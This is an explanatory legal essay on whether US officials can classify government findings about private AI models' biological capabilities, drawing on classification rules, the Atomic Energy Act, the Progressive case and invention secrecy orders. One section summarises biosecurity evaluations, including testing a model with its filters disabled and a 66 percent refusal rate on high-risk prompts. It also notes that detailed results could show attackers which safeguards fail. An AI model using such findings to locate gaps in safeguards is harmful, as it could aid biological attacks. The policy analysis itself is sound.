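# Legal authority to classify government findings about privately developed AI models' biological capabilities

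## What classification is, and what information an AI evaluation produces

Classified national security information is information that an authorized U.S. government official has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure could damage national security. Familiar examples concern the government's own activities, such as war plans, spying and weapons design. A less familiar case is government findings about privately built and owned AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests these models for capabilities that bear on national security, including the ability to help with biological weapons. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent body, the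 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

When a government agency tests a private company's AI model for biological capabilities, it reaches a conclusion about a product the company owns. Whether officials can classify that conclusion, and whether the secrecy would then extend to what the company knows about its own model, depend on how classification works and which information is in question.

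### How information becomes classified

President Obama set the rules for classification in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order still governed the system in August 2025, the date of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). That office, part of the National Archives, supervises classification across the executive branch.

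Officials choose a classification level according to the harm they reasonably expect from a leak. Confidential applies to damage to national security, Secret to serious damage, and Top Secret to exceptionally grave damage. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage, so a general sense that a subject is sensitive is not enough. An official in significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about whether to classify information at all must not classify it. Under the order's express terms, that last rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

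Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs this protection. Only an original classification authority may make it. These authorities are the president, the vice president, agency heads and others whom the president designates, and subordinates who have received the power in writing. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations of the power for fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Of these, 694 were at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential.

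The official who classifies a document marks it with the classification level, his or her identity, the agency, a concise reason, and a date or event at which the classification ends. If the official cannot set an earlier date, the classification lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the sensitivity of the information requires it. Only a few subjects can be classified for more than 25 years from the start, including the identities of human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

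Under the Obama administration's order, information about a dangerous subject is classified only if someone with the authority to classify it decides to do so. The exception is nuclear weapons information, which a separate statute governs. A government scientist who obtains an alarming result but has no classification authority must protect the result and promptly send it to an agency that has both the authority and an interest in the subject. That agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

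Derivative classification applies an earlier classification decision to new documents. An analyst who paraphrases a Secret finding in a new memo marks the memo Secret, and needs no special authority to do so because someone else has already made the decision. The same is true of an employee who follows a classification guide, a document in which an original classification authority lists the elements of a subject that need protection and sets a level for each. A guide lets one original decision cover many documents. For example, an official could write in a guide that how much a tested model helps with a certain kind of weapons work is Secret, and government evaluators would then mark each new report to match without asking again.

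The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of these guides in fiscal year 2024, from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and found deficiencies in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals a connection that meets the usual standards for classification and that no single item reveals. This could matter a good deal for AI testing, because a thousand model answers, sorted by topic and scored by experts, would show where the model is strongest, even if each one is ordinary textbook biology.

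A person may see the result only if an agency has found them eligible (commonly called having a security clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. For the last condition, the Obama administration's order requires someone in the executive branch to determine that the person needs the information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A company engineer who wants a classified test result to repair her employer's product does not obviously meet that standard, unless the agency counts the repair as help with its own work.

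### Trade secrets and controlled unclassified information

A company doesn't need a government decision to keep its information secret. Trade secret law protects commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential, such as an AI developer's unpublished training methods, and gives the owner a remedy against people who steal or misuse it. The owner decides what to protect and may publish it at any time. The government makes those decisions for classified information, and the person who wrote a classified document may have no say in its release.

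Controlled unclassified information is a government category for material that is not classified but still needs some protection. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). An agency can use the label only where a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy requires or permits it to control that type of information; an agency head's general discretion is not enough. The agency does not need original classification authority or a finding of damage to national security to apply the label. Agencies protect proprietary business information this way, among other things. A technical file that a developer gives CAISI in confidence could therefore be both controlled unclassified information at the agency and a trade secret of the company.

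This rule expressly excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, such as the company's own copy, unless the information came from an agency or the private body created or held it on an agency's behalf. The rule binds outsiders only through contracts, grants, memoranda of understanding and similar agreements, so a company that receives a controlled report from CAISI has the duties set out in its agreement with CAISI.

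### What a biological capability evaluation measures

A biological capability evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone carry out biological work, including work on weapons. This help is usually called uplift, which *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a model outperforms another information tool, such as a search engine, on a set of tasks. The paper criticizes existing tests for looking almost exclusively at whether the model gives right answers. This criticism is fair, because a model that correctly recites information found in any library will score well on such a test but add very little to the danger.

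SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an AI evaluation in practice. SecureBio, a private evaluator, tested a model that OpenAI released to a limited set of organizations in June 2026. OpenAI disabled its biological content filters for the assessment so that the testers could see what the model was able to do without the restrictions public users would face.

The testers began with four written tests of difficult questions about biological research and laboratory work. The model outscored every human expert on all four, and on three it also outscored every model SecureBio had tested before. On an open-response test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 68 percent, about nine points above OpenAI's previous flagship. The testers then gave it multi-step tasks that required planning, writing code and using scientific software. When SecureBio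 asked it to rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers, it recovered an average of 82 percent of the original tools' performance. Finally, SecureBio's biologists questioned a version of the model without its trained refusals. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks (tasks that serve both legitimate and harmful ends), though a human still had to supply judgment and perspective.

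None of these tests had a novice attempt laboratory work, so they measure the help a model offers rather than what an attacker would achieve with it.

SecureBio also tested the model's safeguards after its release. The model answered 99 percent of safe prompts but refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones. The best performers on the same test refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk prompts.

The results of a biological evaluation can show a would-be attacker which model to use, which part of the work to ask it about, and which safeguards will fail to stop him, all of which saves him some trial and error. Ackerman and colleagues put 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats to a freely available model to find the points on the path to a weapon where it gives the most assistance. Fifteen experts, some of them specialists in covert operations rather than biology, rated the answers for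 accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to public safety and how readily a user would accept them. The researchers published the method but withheld the model's name. They explained that the model refused so few requests that publicizing its performance could be an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it became known.

SecureBio, by contrast, published the scores and the refusal rate of a named model. The two choices are easier to reconcile than they seem, because much depends on the level of detail. A reader who learns that a model refuses 66 percent of high-risk prompts knows that there is a gap but not where it is. A list of the prompts that got through would show where. An official who has to describe the damage from disclosure could do so much more easily for the list than for the percentage.

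Some findings also go out of date faster than others. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes "staggering changes" in models' performance during the study's final three months. A finding that a particular safeguard fails may be out of date within months, so a ten-year default for secrecy seems poorly suited to it. A finding about what a freely downloadable model can do stays relevant longer, because nobody can recall the copies.

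### Five items of information

A government evaluation involves at least five different things, and the government's connection to each is different. The common phrase "classifying the results" is therefore too loose.

1. The model and its weights, which are the numbers that training has set and that determine how the model behaves. The company made them and owns them. What the testers receive may differ from the public product: developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST.

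2. The company's own test results. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, tests biological capability itself before each release and uses outside evaluators as well. Results of this kind are privately generated information, meaning that people outside government created them and did so under no government contract.

3. The government's test questions and methods. These can be sensitive before anyone has run them on a model, since a good set of questions indicates which steps experts think are hard and important. Ackerman and colleagues point out that their own set carries less risk because it comes without model answers.

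4. The transcripts of the test. Their origin is mixed, as government employees write the prompts and a private company's model generates the replies. The replies may contain the hazardous material itself. If the testers reach the model through the company's servers, the company may have a copy; if they run it inside a classified facility, which CAISI's agreements with developers allow for, it may have none.

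5. The government finding, which is the conclusion the agency draws. It might be a single sentence: this model gives more help than a search engine with one kind of task, and its safeguards fail for another.

The finding looks like the simplest of the five to classify, because officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and here a federal employee reached the conclusion and recorded it in a federal document. But the finding is about a private company's property. Suppose the company's safety team ran a similar test a month earlier and recorded the same conclusion in its own files, and an official now classifies the agency's document as Secret. The status of the agency's document is clear, but the company's file contains the same fact in nearly the same words, and the government did not own, produce or control that file. Treating the two documents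 separately does not resolve the difficulty, because the Obama administration's order defines information to include "any knowledge that can be communicated", as well as documents, so long as it has the required connection to the government.

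## 1946 to 2001: the Atomic Energy Act makes privately generated nuclear information secret

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. Both versions make nuclear information secret because of its subject, whoever created it, and neither has an ownership-or-control test. If the safety team in the earlier example had written down a finding about atomic bomb design instead of biology, the company's own file could contain a government secret even if no federal employee had ever seen it.

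### How Congress came to define Restricted Data

Scientists acting on their own were the first to keep nuclear information secret. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues not to publish work on nuclear fission because he feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* reports that the effort failed that year and that the government's uranium committee had no interest in imposing controls. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for a committee of scientists to review papers on fission before publication and send the sensitive ones only to a few researchers. One paper that American scientists had already withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists also tested graphite, but they got the measurement wrong and spent the rest of the war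 trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have restricted technical information but not the basic science it related to. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. Early in 1946 they also learned of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada, which added to their worry that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave nuclear information too little protection. The final law of August 1, 1946, controlled almost all nuclear information, including basic research.

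Congress named the protected category Restricted Data. The current definition dates from 1954 and covers all data concerning:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium; and
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Read literally, the third branch of the definition covers even the workings of an ordinary power station. The government has kept that definition but narrowed its reach by releasing information. The Energy Department's current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), presume that most information about civilian power reactors is unclassified.

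None of the three branches covers biology. The same rules list biology and medicine among the basic sciences that officials presume to be unclassified. A finding that an AI model gives useful help with a pathogen therefore can't be Restricted Data, however dangerous it is.

The 1954 Act changed the definition of Restricted Data only slightly. Congress added weapon design to a list that had mentioned only manufacture and use, and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material" and "power" with "energy". It made a larger change to the test for releasing data. Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. Almost any useful fact about a reactor might fail that test. The 1954 Act allows release if publication would not create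 "undue risk", so officials can accept some risk for a good enough reason. Congress loosened the test because it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, which they could not do without the data. In April 1955 the Commission began issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data in their own businesses.

### Born secret

Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it. Unlike other classified information, it does not require an official's decision to classify it, and the government decides only whether to release it. Such information is commonly called "born secret" or "born classified."

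Congress did not expressly designate Restricted Data as classified information. Quist points out that the Act implies this status by providing for the data's declassification, which would make no sense if the data were not already classified. The argument for treating the data as classified from the moment it exists is that someone might make a nuclear discovery so important that it needs protection before any official has heard of it.

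The Act restricts what people may do with Restricted Data after they create it, but doesn't forbid them to create it, whether by hand or, as some recent bills contemplate, with an AI system. Quist notes that someone could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it, because he lacked a security clearance or a need to know.

### Declassification, penalties and injunctions

Section 2162 of title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the Commission to determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data it can publish without undue risk, and then to declassify that data. The Energy Department now does this work. If the data mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments decide together, and the president settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, the data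 remain classified, but the military can protect them in much the same way as its other secrets.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials deciding whether to classify or release nuclear information consider whether knowledgeable people already know it so widely that keeping it secret would damage the classification system's credibility. They also consider whether releasing it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit public debate or economic growth. They may not keep information secret to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

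Restricted Data, unlike other classified information, has no expiry date. It stays secret until an authorized person declassifies it, even if it leaks. If a leak is authoritative or credible enough, the Energy Department considers whether to declassify the information. Until then, government employees with access to Restricted Data may not confirm that the published version is accurate.

Under the Act's criminal provisions, in section 2274 of title 42, someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Someone who only has reason to believe that the disclosure will have such an effect faces up to ten years. Both penalties apply even if the person obtained the information lawfully. An honest publisher is unlikely to intend either effect but could well have reason to believe that one will follow, particularly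 after the Energy Department has explained the danger in a letter.

Section 2280 allows the Attorney General to ask a federal court for an injunction against anyone who has violated the Act or is about to do so. The government can therefore try to stop a disclosure before it happens, as well as punish it afterwards.

For three decades the government did not need to go to court, because the people it approached complied. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences, destroyed the printing plates and burned or otherwise disposed of 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies were doing private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges under Commission permits, and they stopped when the Commission asked them to. Neither episode settled whether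 the government could have forced an unwilling private party to comply.

### The *Progressive* case and the law on prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it occurs. American courts are more suspicious of such orders than of punishment afterward, because the orders keep the public from hearing the speech and judging its value.

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law allowed judges to shut down newspapers that they found malicious, scandalous and defamatory, and local officials had used it against a paper that accused them of protecting gangsters. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. But Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for a few exceptional cases. He wrote that nobody would question that the government might, in wartime, prevent publication of the sailing dates of troop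 ships or the number and location of troops.

Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to use that exception against the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which were publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. Its short joint opinion held only that the government carries a heavy burden to justify a prior restraint and had not met it. The justices gave their reasons in separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have required proof that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. White also stressed that Congress had not authorized injunctions of this kind. Classification alone therefore did not justify an injunction, but two of the six justices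 in the majority left open the possibility of one if the harm were graver and a statute authorized it.

The Carter administration thought it had such a case in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance. He had read encyclopedias and textbooks, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission, and questioned many scientists and officials. He and his editors wanted to show that the supposed secret was available to anyone who looked, and that secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

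The editors sent a draft to the Energy Department and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued in March 1979. According to Quist, this is the only time the government has taken a noncompliant private party to court over Restricted Data.

The two sides disagreed about how much of the article was already public. The magazine's experts pointed to sources such as an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors, and argued that a competent physicist could work out the rest. The government's experts, including Hans Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut 29 years before, replied that the central design concepts did not appear in the open literature. Under a strict born-secret theory, the dispute would not have mattered much. Information that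 fits the definition remains Restricted Data until the government releases it, so how Morland obtained it would be no defense.

Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 1979, relying on more than the definition. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb takes enormous resources, but he found that the article contained concepts the public did not have and might allow a medium-sized country to develop the weapon faster. He compared the technical details to the troop movements in *Near* and concluded that they fell within that case's narrow exception.

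Warren gave several reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers case. The Papers were a history of events at least three years old, and the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment. In 1979, by contrast, the government had a specific statute that covered the information and authorized an injunction. Warren also concluded that publication would cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and so met Stewart's standard. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously injure its freedom to publish, but wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war.

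The weakest part of this reasoning is the word "immediate". A troop ship can sink the day after a newspaper prints its route. A country that read Morland's article would still have needed fission bombs, materials, test sites and probably years of work. Warren in effect accepted a less immediate harm because the possible disaster was so large, which is a defensible way to think about risk but is not what Stewart wrote. Warren's argument from the statute is stronger, since White had treated the lack of a statute as important.

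The magazine appealed, and a federal appeals court in Chicago heard the arguments on September 13, 1979. Three days later a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a long letter to a senator from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that set out much the same information as the magazine's article. The government could no longer keep the information secret, so it dropped the case the next day. The court then dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the injunction had been lawful, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

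Warren's opinion is therefore a single trial judge's preliminary ruling, which no other court has to follow. It shows that the government can persuade a judge to stop a private publication under the Atomic Energy Act for six months. No appellate court has decided whether the Constitution allows this, or whether the born-secret doctrine is valid for information that a private person worked out alone. By suing, the government also told readers that Morland had got something important right, which is a practical problem with lawsuits of this kind.

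### A statute for companies' own security plans

In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, wanted to protect the details of how companies guarded their reactors and fuel against theft and sabotage. The executive order then in force allowed the agency to classify information about the government's own programs for guarding nuclear material, but these security arrangements belonged to the companies. So the agency asked Congress for a law, and in 1980 Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act.

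The section created a category of unclassified information called Safeguards Information, which the government does not usually own. It prohibits unauthorized disclosure that "could reasonably be expected" to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on national security, by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. An earlier version covered disclosures that "could have" such an effect, but legislators worried that this wording would not require the agency to show even a slight probability of harm. They also rejected "is likely to", because it would have required the agency to prove that harm was more likely than not.

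This is evidence of the limits of executive orders. The agency had good reason to interpret its classification power broadly, and the information could have helped someone attack a nuclear plant. It still concluded that it needed a statute to control private companies' information about their own property.

### The Energy Department's rule on private information

The Energy Department first published general rules on Restricted Data at the end of 1997. Its 2018 rewrite of those rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, moved the provision on private information to its current location, 10 C.F.R. § 1045.90.

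That section answers a question that closely follows the ownership-or-control test. Can information be Restricted Data if a private entity generated it and the government does not own, produce or control it? The answer is "Yes", with three conditions:

1. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make the decision personally and may not delegate it.
2. The decision must be in writing.
3. The department must then notify the public through the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal.

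The notice does not have to reveal anything about the decision's content. It must protect national security and the interests of the private party, who may not want competitors to learn what the department found important.

This procedure fits awkwardly with the phrase "born secret". If information is secret from the moment of its creation, it is hard to see what the Secretary's signature adds, and the phrase is inaccurate if secrecy begins only with that signature. The timing would matter a great deal to a company that sent an enrichment calculation to a colleague abroad a few days before receiving the Secretary's decision.

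Read literally, the doctrine makes the signature a formal record of something already true. The Act's wording supports this view. Congress covered "all data" on the listed subjects and made no exception for private data awaiting a decision, and a department cannot repeal part of a statute with a regulation. Quist goes further and writes that the government has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data, only the power to declassify it. Some of the department's own rules also support the literal view. New information that fits the definition is "presumed classified" until the department's classification director assesses it. Anyone who generates or possesses material that may contain Restricted Data must also have it reviewed before making it public, with no exception for people outside government.

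The opposite view is that private information becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary decides that it is. Section 1045.90 supports this view because it provides that the department "may classify" private information, and only by a written decision. Even when new information concerns a covered subject, the department's test requires officials to reasonably expect that its release would cause undue risk to the common defense and security. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they cannot classify it. A literal born-secret rule would leave no room for such doubt, because the information would already be secret.

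Quist tries to reconcile the two by separating decisions that officials make together. They first ask whether new information fits the definition of Restricted Data and, if it does, whether they can declassify it immediately. On this account, a decision "not to classify" is an immediate declassification. But Quist doubts that the Act allows officials to release information merely because they are unsure it needs protection.

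The rule most plausibly limits what the department will do without changing the statute. Officials below the Deputy Secretary cannot declare a company's research to be Restricted Data, which protects companies from overeager classification officials. But the lack of a signed declaration does not necessarily make it legal for a company to publish a new bomb design. A prosecutor could still argue that the Act covered the design all along, and the company would have to answer with the department's rule and the unfairness of punishing people for disclosing a secret that no one had identified.

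In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set many of the department's regulations to lapse automatically unless officials renewed them. The regulations on nuclear classification, which include this rule, would have lapsed on July 13, 2031. The department withdrew the measure on July 9, 2026, four days before it was due to take effect, because of critical comments. An identical proposal was still pending when Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) described the withdrawal. Neither version would have changed the wording of section 1045.90. If the rule lapsed, private nuclear information would still be subject to the Act, but companies would lose the requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decide in person.

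### SILEX: the rule applied to a private technology

The Energy Department first used the rule on June 26, 2001, for a laser method of enriching uranium that Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing for years. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, but reactors and bombs depend on the much rarer uranium-235. The method, called SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), separates the two with a laser tuned to a precise frequency, which affects material containing one isotope more than material containing the other.

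The Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. Enriched uranium is a special nuclear material, so a method of enriching it falls under the second branch of the definition, even if the inventor intends only to make fuel for power stations. A method that makes cheaper reactor fuel could also help a government build a bomb.

The decision covered only "certain" information about SILEX, which is consistent with the department's rules. Those rules presume that general descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced are unclassified, and that the details of critical steps and components are Restricted Data. The company could therefore tell investors that it used lasers to separate isotopes, but it could not publish information that would let a competitor or a foreign weapons program copy the equipment.

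Silex Systems still owned its technology after the government classified it, and licensed it to General Electric in 2006. But the company could no longer freely choose whom to tell about it, because people need the government's permission to see Restricted Data. This is a serious restriction for a company that has to recruit engineers and raise money, but much less severe than a ban on the technology.

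The case also raised the born-secret problem. On the literal view, the sensitive parts of the company's files had been Restricted Data since its scientists wrote them, years before the Secretary's decision. On the other view, they became Restricted Data on June 26, 2001. The department did not have to choose between these views, because the company did not fight the decision the way *The Progressive* had.

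The SILEX decision was the first to classify privately generated information under the department's rule, according to Quist. It is uncertain whether there have been others since. Any later decision should have produced a notice in the Federal Register, but the notice may have been too vague to identify the technology. An informal request of the kind that stopped the centrifuge companies in the 1960s would not require a notice.

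## 1951 to 1999: attempts to restrict private inventions and cryptography

The Atomic Energy Act covers private information because of its subject. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions on any subject, including biology, but only once someone applies for a patent. In 1978 the government used it to impose secrecy orders on private researchers in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. After public protests, officials lifted the orders within months and asked researchers to cooperate instead.

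### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a description that lets a skilled person make and use the invention. That description can be more dangerous than the product. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer told Congress about a paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. He said that no one given a barrel of the paint could copy it in any reasonable time, but that a patent application for it was "a book which tells the complete story". The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a critical study of secrecy orders, recounts his testimony.

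The government first issued these orders during the First World War, and the 1951 Act extended them into peacetime. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* contains the current procedure for private inventions:

1. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens new applications against a list of sensitive technologies. The list from 1971 included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government has since released a 2009 version with nearly everything except the broad headings blacked out.
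2. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publication "might" be detrimental to national security, he lets the Energy Department, the Defense Department and other designated defense agencies inspect the application. Everyone who sees it signs a dated acknowledgment.
3. If one of those agencies concludes that publication "would" be detrimental, it notifies the Commissioner, who must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent.
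4. The order lasts up to a year in peacetime. The Commissioner renews it each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy.

The agency's opinion is binding. The Patent Office can point out that someone has already published the invention, but it can't refuse to issue the order. Unlike an official who classifies a document, the agency doesn't have to identify or describe the damage it expects. The House committee called this standard "subjective and absolute", and found that defense agencies had delegated the decision to officials far below their leadership.

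Under a secrecy order, the inventor and others who know of the invention may not disclose it without permission. An inventor who discloses it anyway risks prison and a fine, and the Patent Office can declare the invention abandoned, which forfeits any claim against the government over it. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of order, which vary in strictness: one that permits patent filings in certain foreign countries, one that applies the usual rules for classified material, and a general order for everything else.

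An inventor can petition for permission to disclose the invention or for an end to the order, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to a defense agency, which decides it. The office expects to receive only about five petitions a year to lift an order. An inventor can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor (2026) argues in the law review note *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that success is unlikely because the inventor may never learn why the agency objected.

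Secrecy orders can also outlast the reasons for them. In 1963 the Patent Office issued one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles that a Michigan company made for a military aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of classified scrap would have been expensive, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975.

### Private inventions and compensation

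The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep an invention secret without having a property interest in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2011* called it remarkable that this power extends to privately generated inventions the government does not "own or control". The ownership-or-control test excludes such information from ordinary classification. President Carter's 1978 order protected most private research from classification but expressly left the Act unchanged.

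In return, Congress gave inventors a right to compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any government use of the invention. An inventor can file a claim with the agency that asked for secrecy once the Patent Office has found that it would grant the patent if not for the order. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay no more than 75 percent of what it considers just compensation, and the inventor has to sue for the rest.

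Few inventors have received much compensation. The Defense Department told the House committee that it had received 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders. It had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. Defense agencies argued that an inventor loses nothing if the government is the only possible customer and does not buy. The committee concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". The underlying difficulty is proving what a product would have earned if the order had not kept it off the market.

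At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Two less authoritative sources, the video *Your patent sucks* and *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), put the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543. The second also gives 102 new orders and 30 rescissions for fiscal 2025, which is consistent with the official 2024 total.

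Most of these secrecy orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order. The Patent Office reported 76 of them from fiscal 2020 through 2024, with yearly totals ranging from 29 in 2021 to none in 2024. Nestor calculates that John Doe orders affect less than 0.003 percent of patent applications.

Their rarity is one reason the Act's constitutionality remains uncertain. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or tested the Act against the First Amendment. Nestor argues that an order on a private inventor may be an unconstitutional prior restraint. She reasons that if the government could not stop newspapers from printing its own classified history of the Vietnam War, it should find it harder to suppress information that originated privately. She concedes that some inventions are dangerous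 enough to justify an order, so a court might uphold the Act in general but reject a particular use of it.

The government can reasonably reply that an inventor who asks it for a monopoly can expect conditions. But the statute directs the Commissioner to order that "the invention be kept secret", which goes well beyond refusing to grant a patent.

### Why a company that files no application escapes

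The Patent Office screens only inventions submitted in patent applications, so it doesn't screen those that a company keeps as trade secrets or that a scientist publishes without applying for a patent. The House committee complained that this left private inventors with a poor choice between making their discoveries public without ownership protection and seeking a patent at the risk of losing control of them.

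Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), acknowledged the gap in 1979. He said that if an inventor had chosen to publish in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, so its director had strong reason to want broader control.

The gap may have widened since. American law allows an inventor to publish first and apply for a patent within a year, and a 2013 change extended this grace period to more kinds of disclosure abroad. By the time the Patent Office sees such an application, foreign governments may have read about the invention. Nestor considers this a serious weakness in the Act, although companies that want patents in countries with stricter rules still have a reason to keep their inventions secret until they file. They can't avoid the screening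 by filing overseas first, because they need a license from the Patent Office to do that.

An AI developer can easily stay outside the patent system by relying on trade secret law. A test result showing that a model helps with work on a pathogen isn't an invention, and the company would have no reason to put it in a patent application. If the company sought a patent on a new testing method, a secrecy order could cover the method, but probably not the models' test results.

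### The dispute over cryptography

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, and warned that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he did. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the office did not justify the order or say how long it would last or whether he could appeal.

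Carl Nicolai and his partners received an order that same April. They had invented the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for CB radios and telephones that cost about $100, far less than similar devices. According to Time, the NSA had already offered them research contracts and then consulting work, and they had turned down both. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the order came with no explanation of who wanted it or why.

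The NSA was divided over Nicolai's device, according to an internal history excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications both thought the invention should not be classified. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that it made sophisticated use of well-known techniques, and that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate argued for secrecy. Under the Act, this disagreement had no effect on the outcome, because the Patent Office must obey the agency and cannot weigh dissent within it.

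Both inventors protested, and the press took up their cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

The NSA also worried that published research could give foreign governments codes that the agency could not break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. Research could also help them attack American codes, and this danger was long-lasting because the government replaced its equipment slowly. Some of its machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to remain in use until 2030.

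Some later accounts report that Inman wanted authority over cryptography like the Energy Department's authority over nuclear research. The argument for treating nuclear data as born secret applies to some extent to codes too. But banks and other businesses needed strong encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage. Wallerstein notes that too much secrecy could therefore harm national security, a problem that hardly arises with hydrogen bomb designs.

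Researchers had reason to suspect that the government would use any available power to restrict their work. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at a forthcoming conference might violate the Arms Export Control Act. The conference went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would give the presenters legal backing. Inman denied that the NSA had tried to suppress the work, citing a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own.

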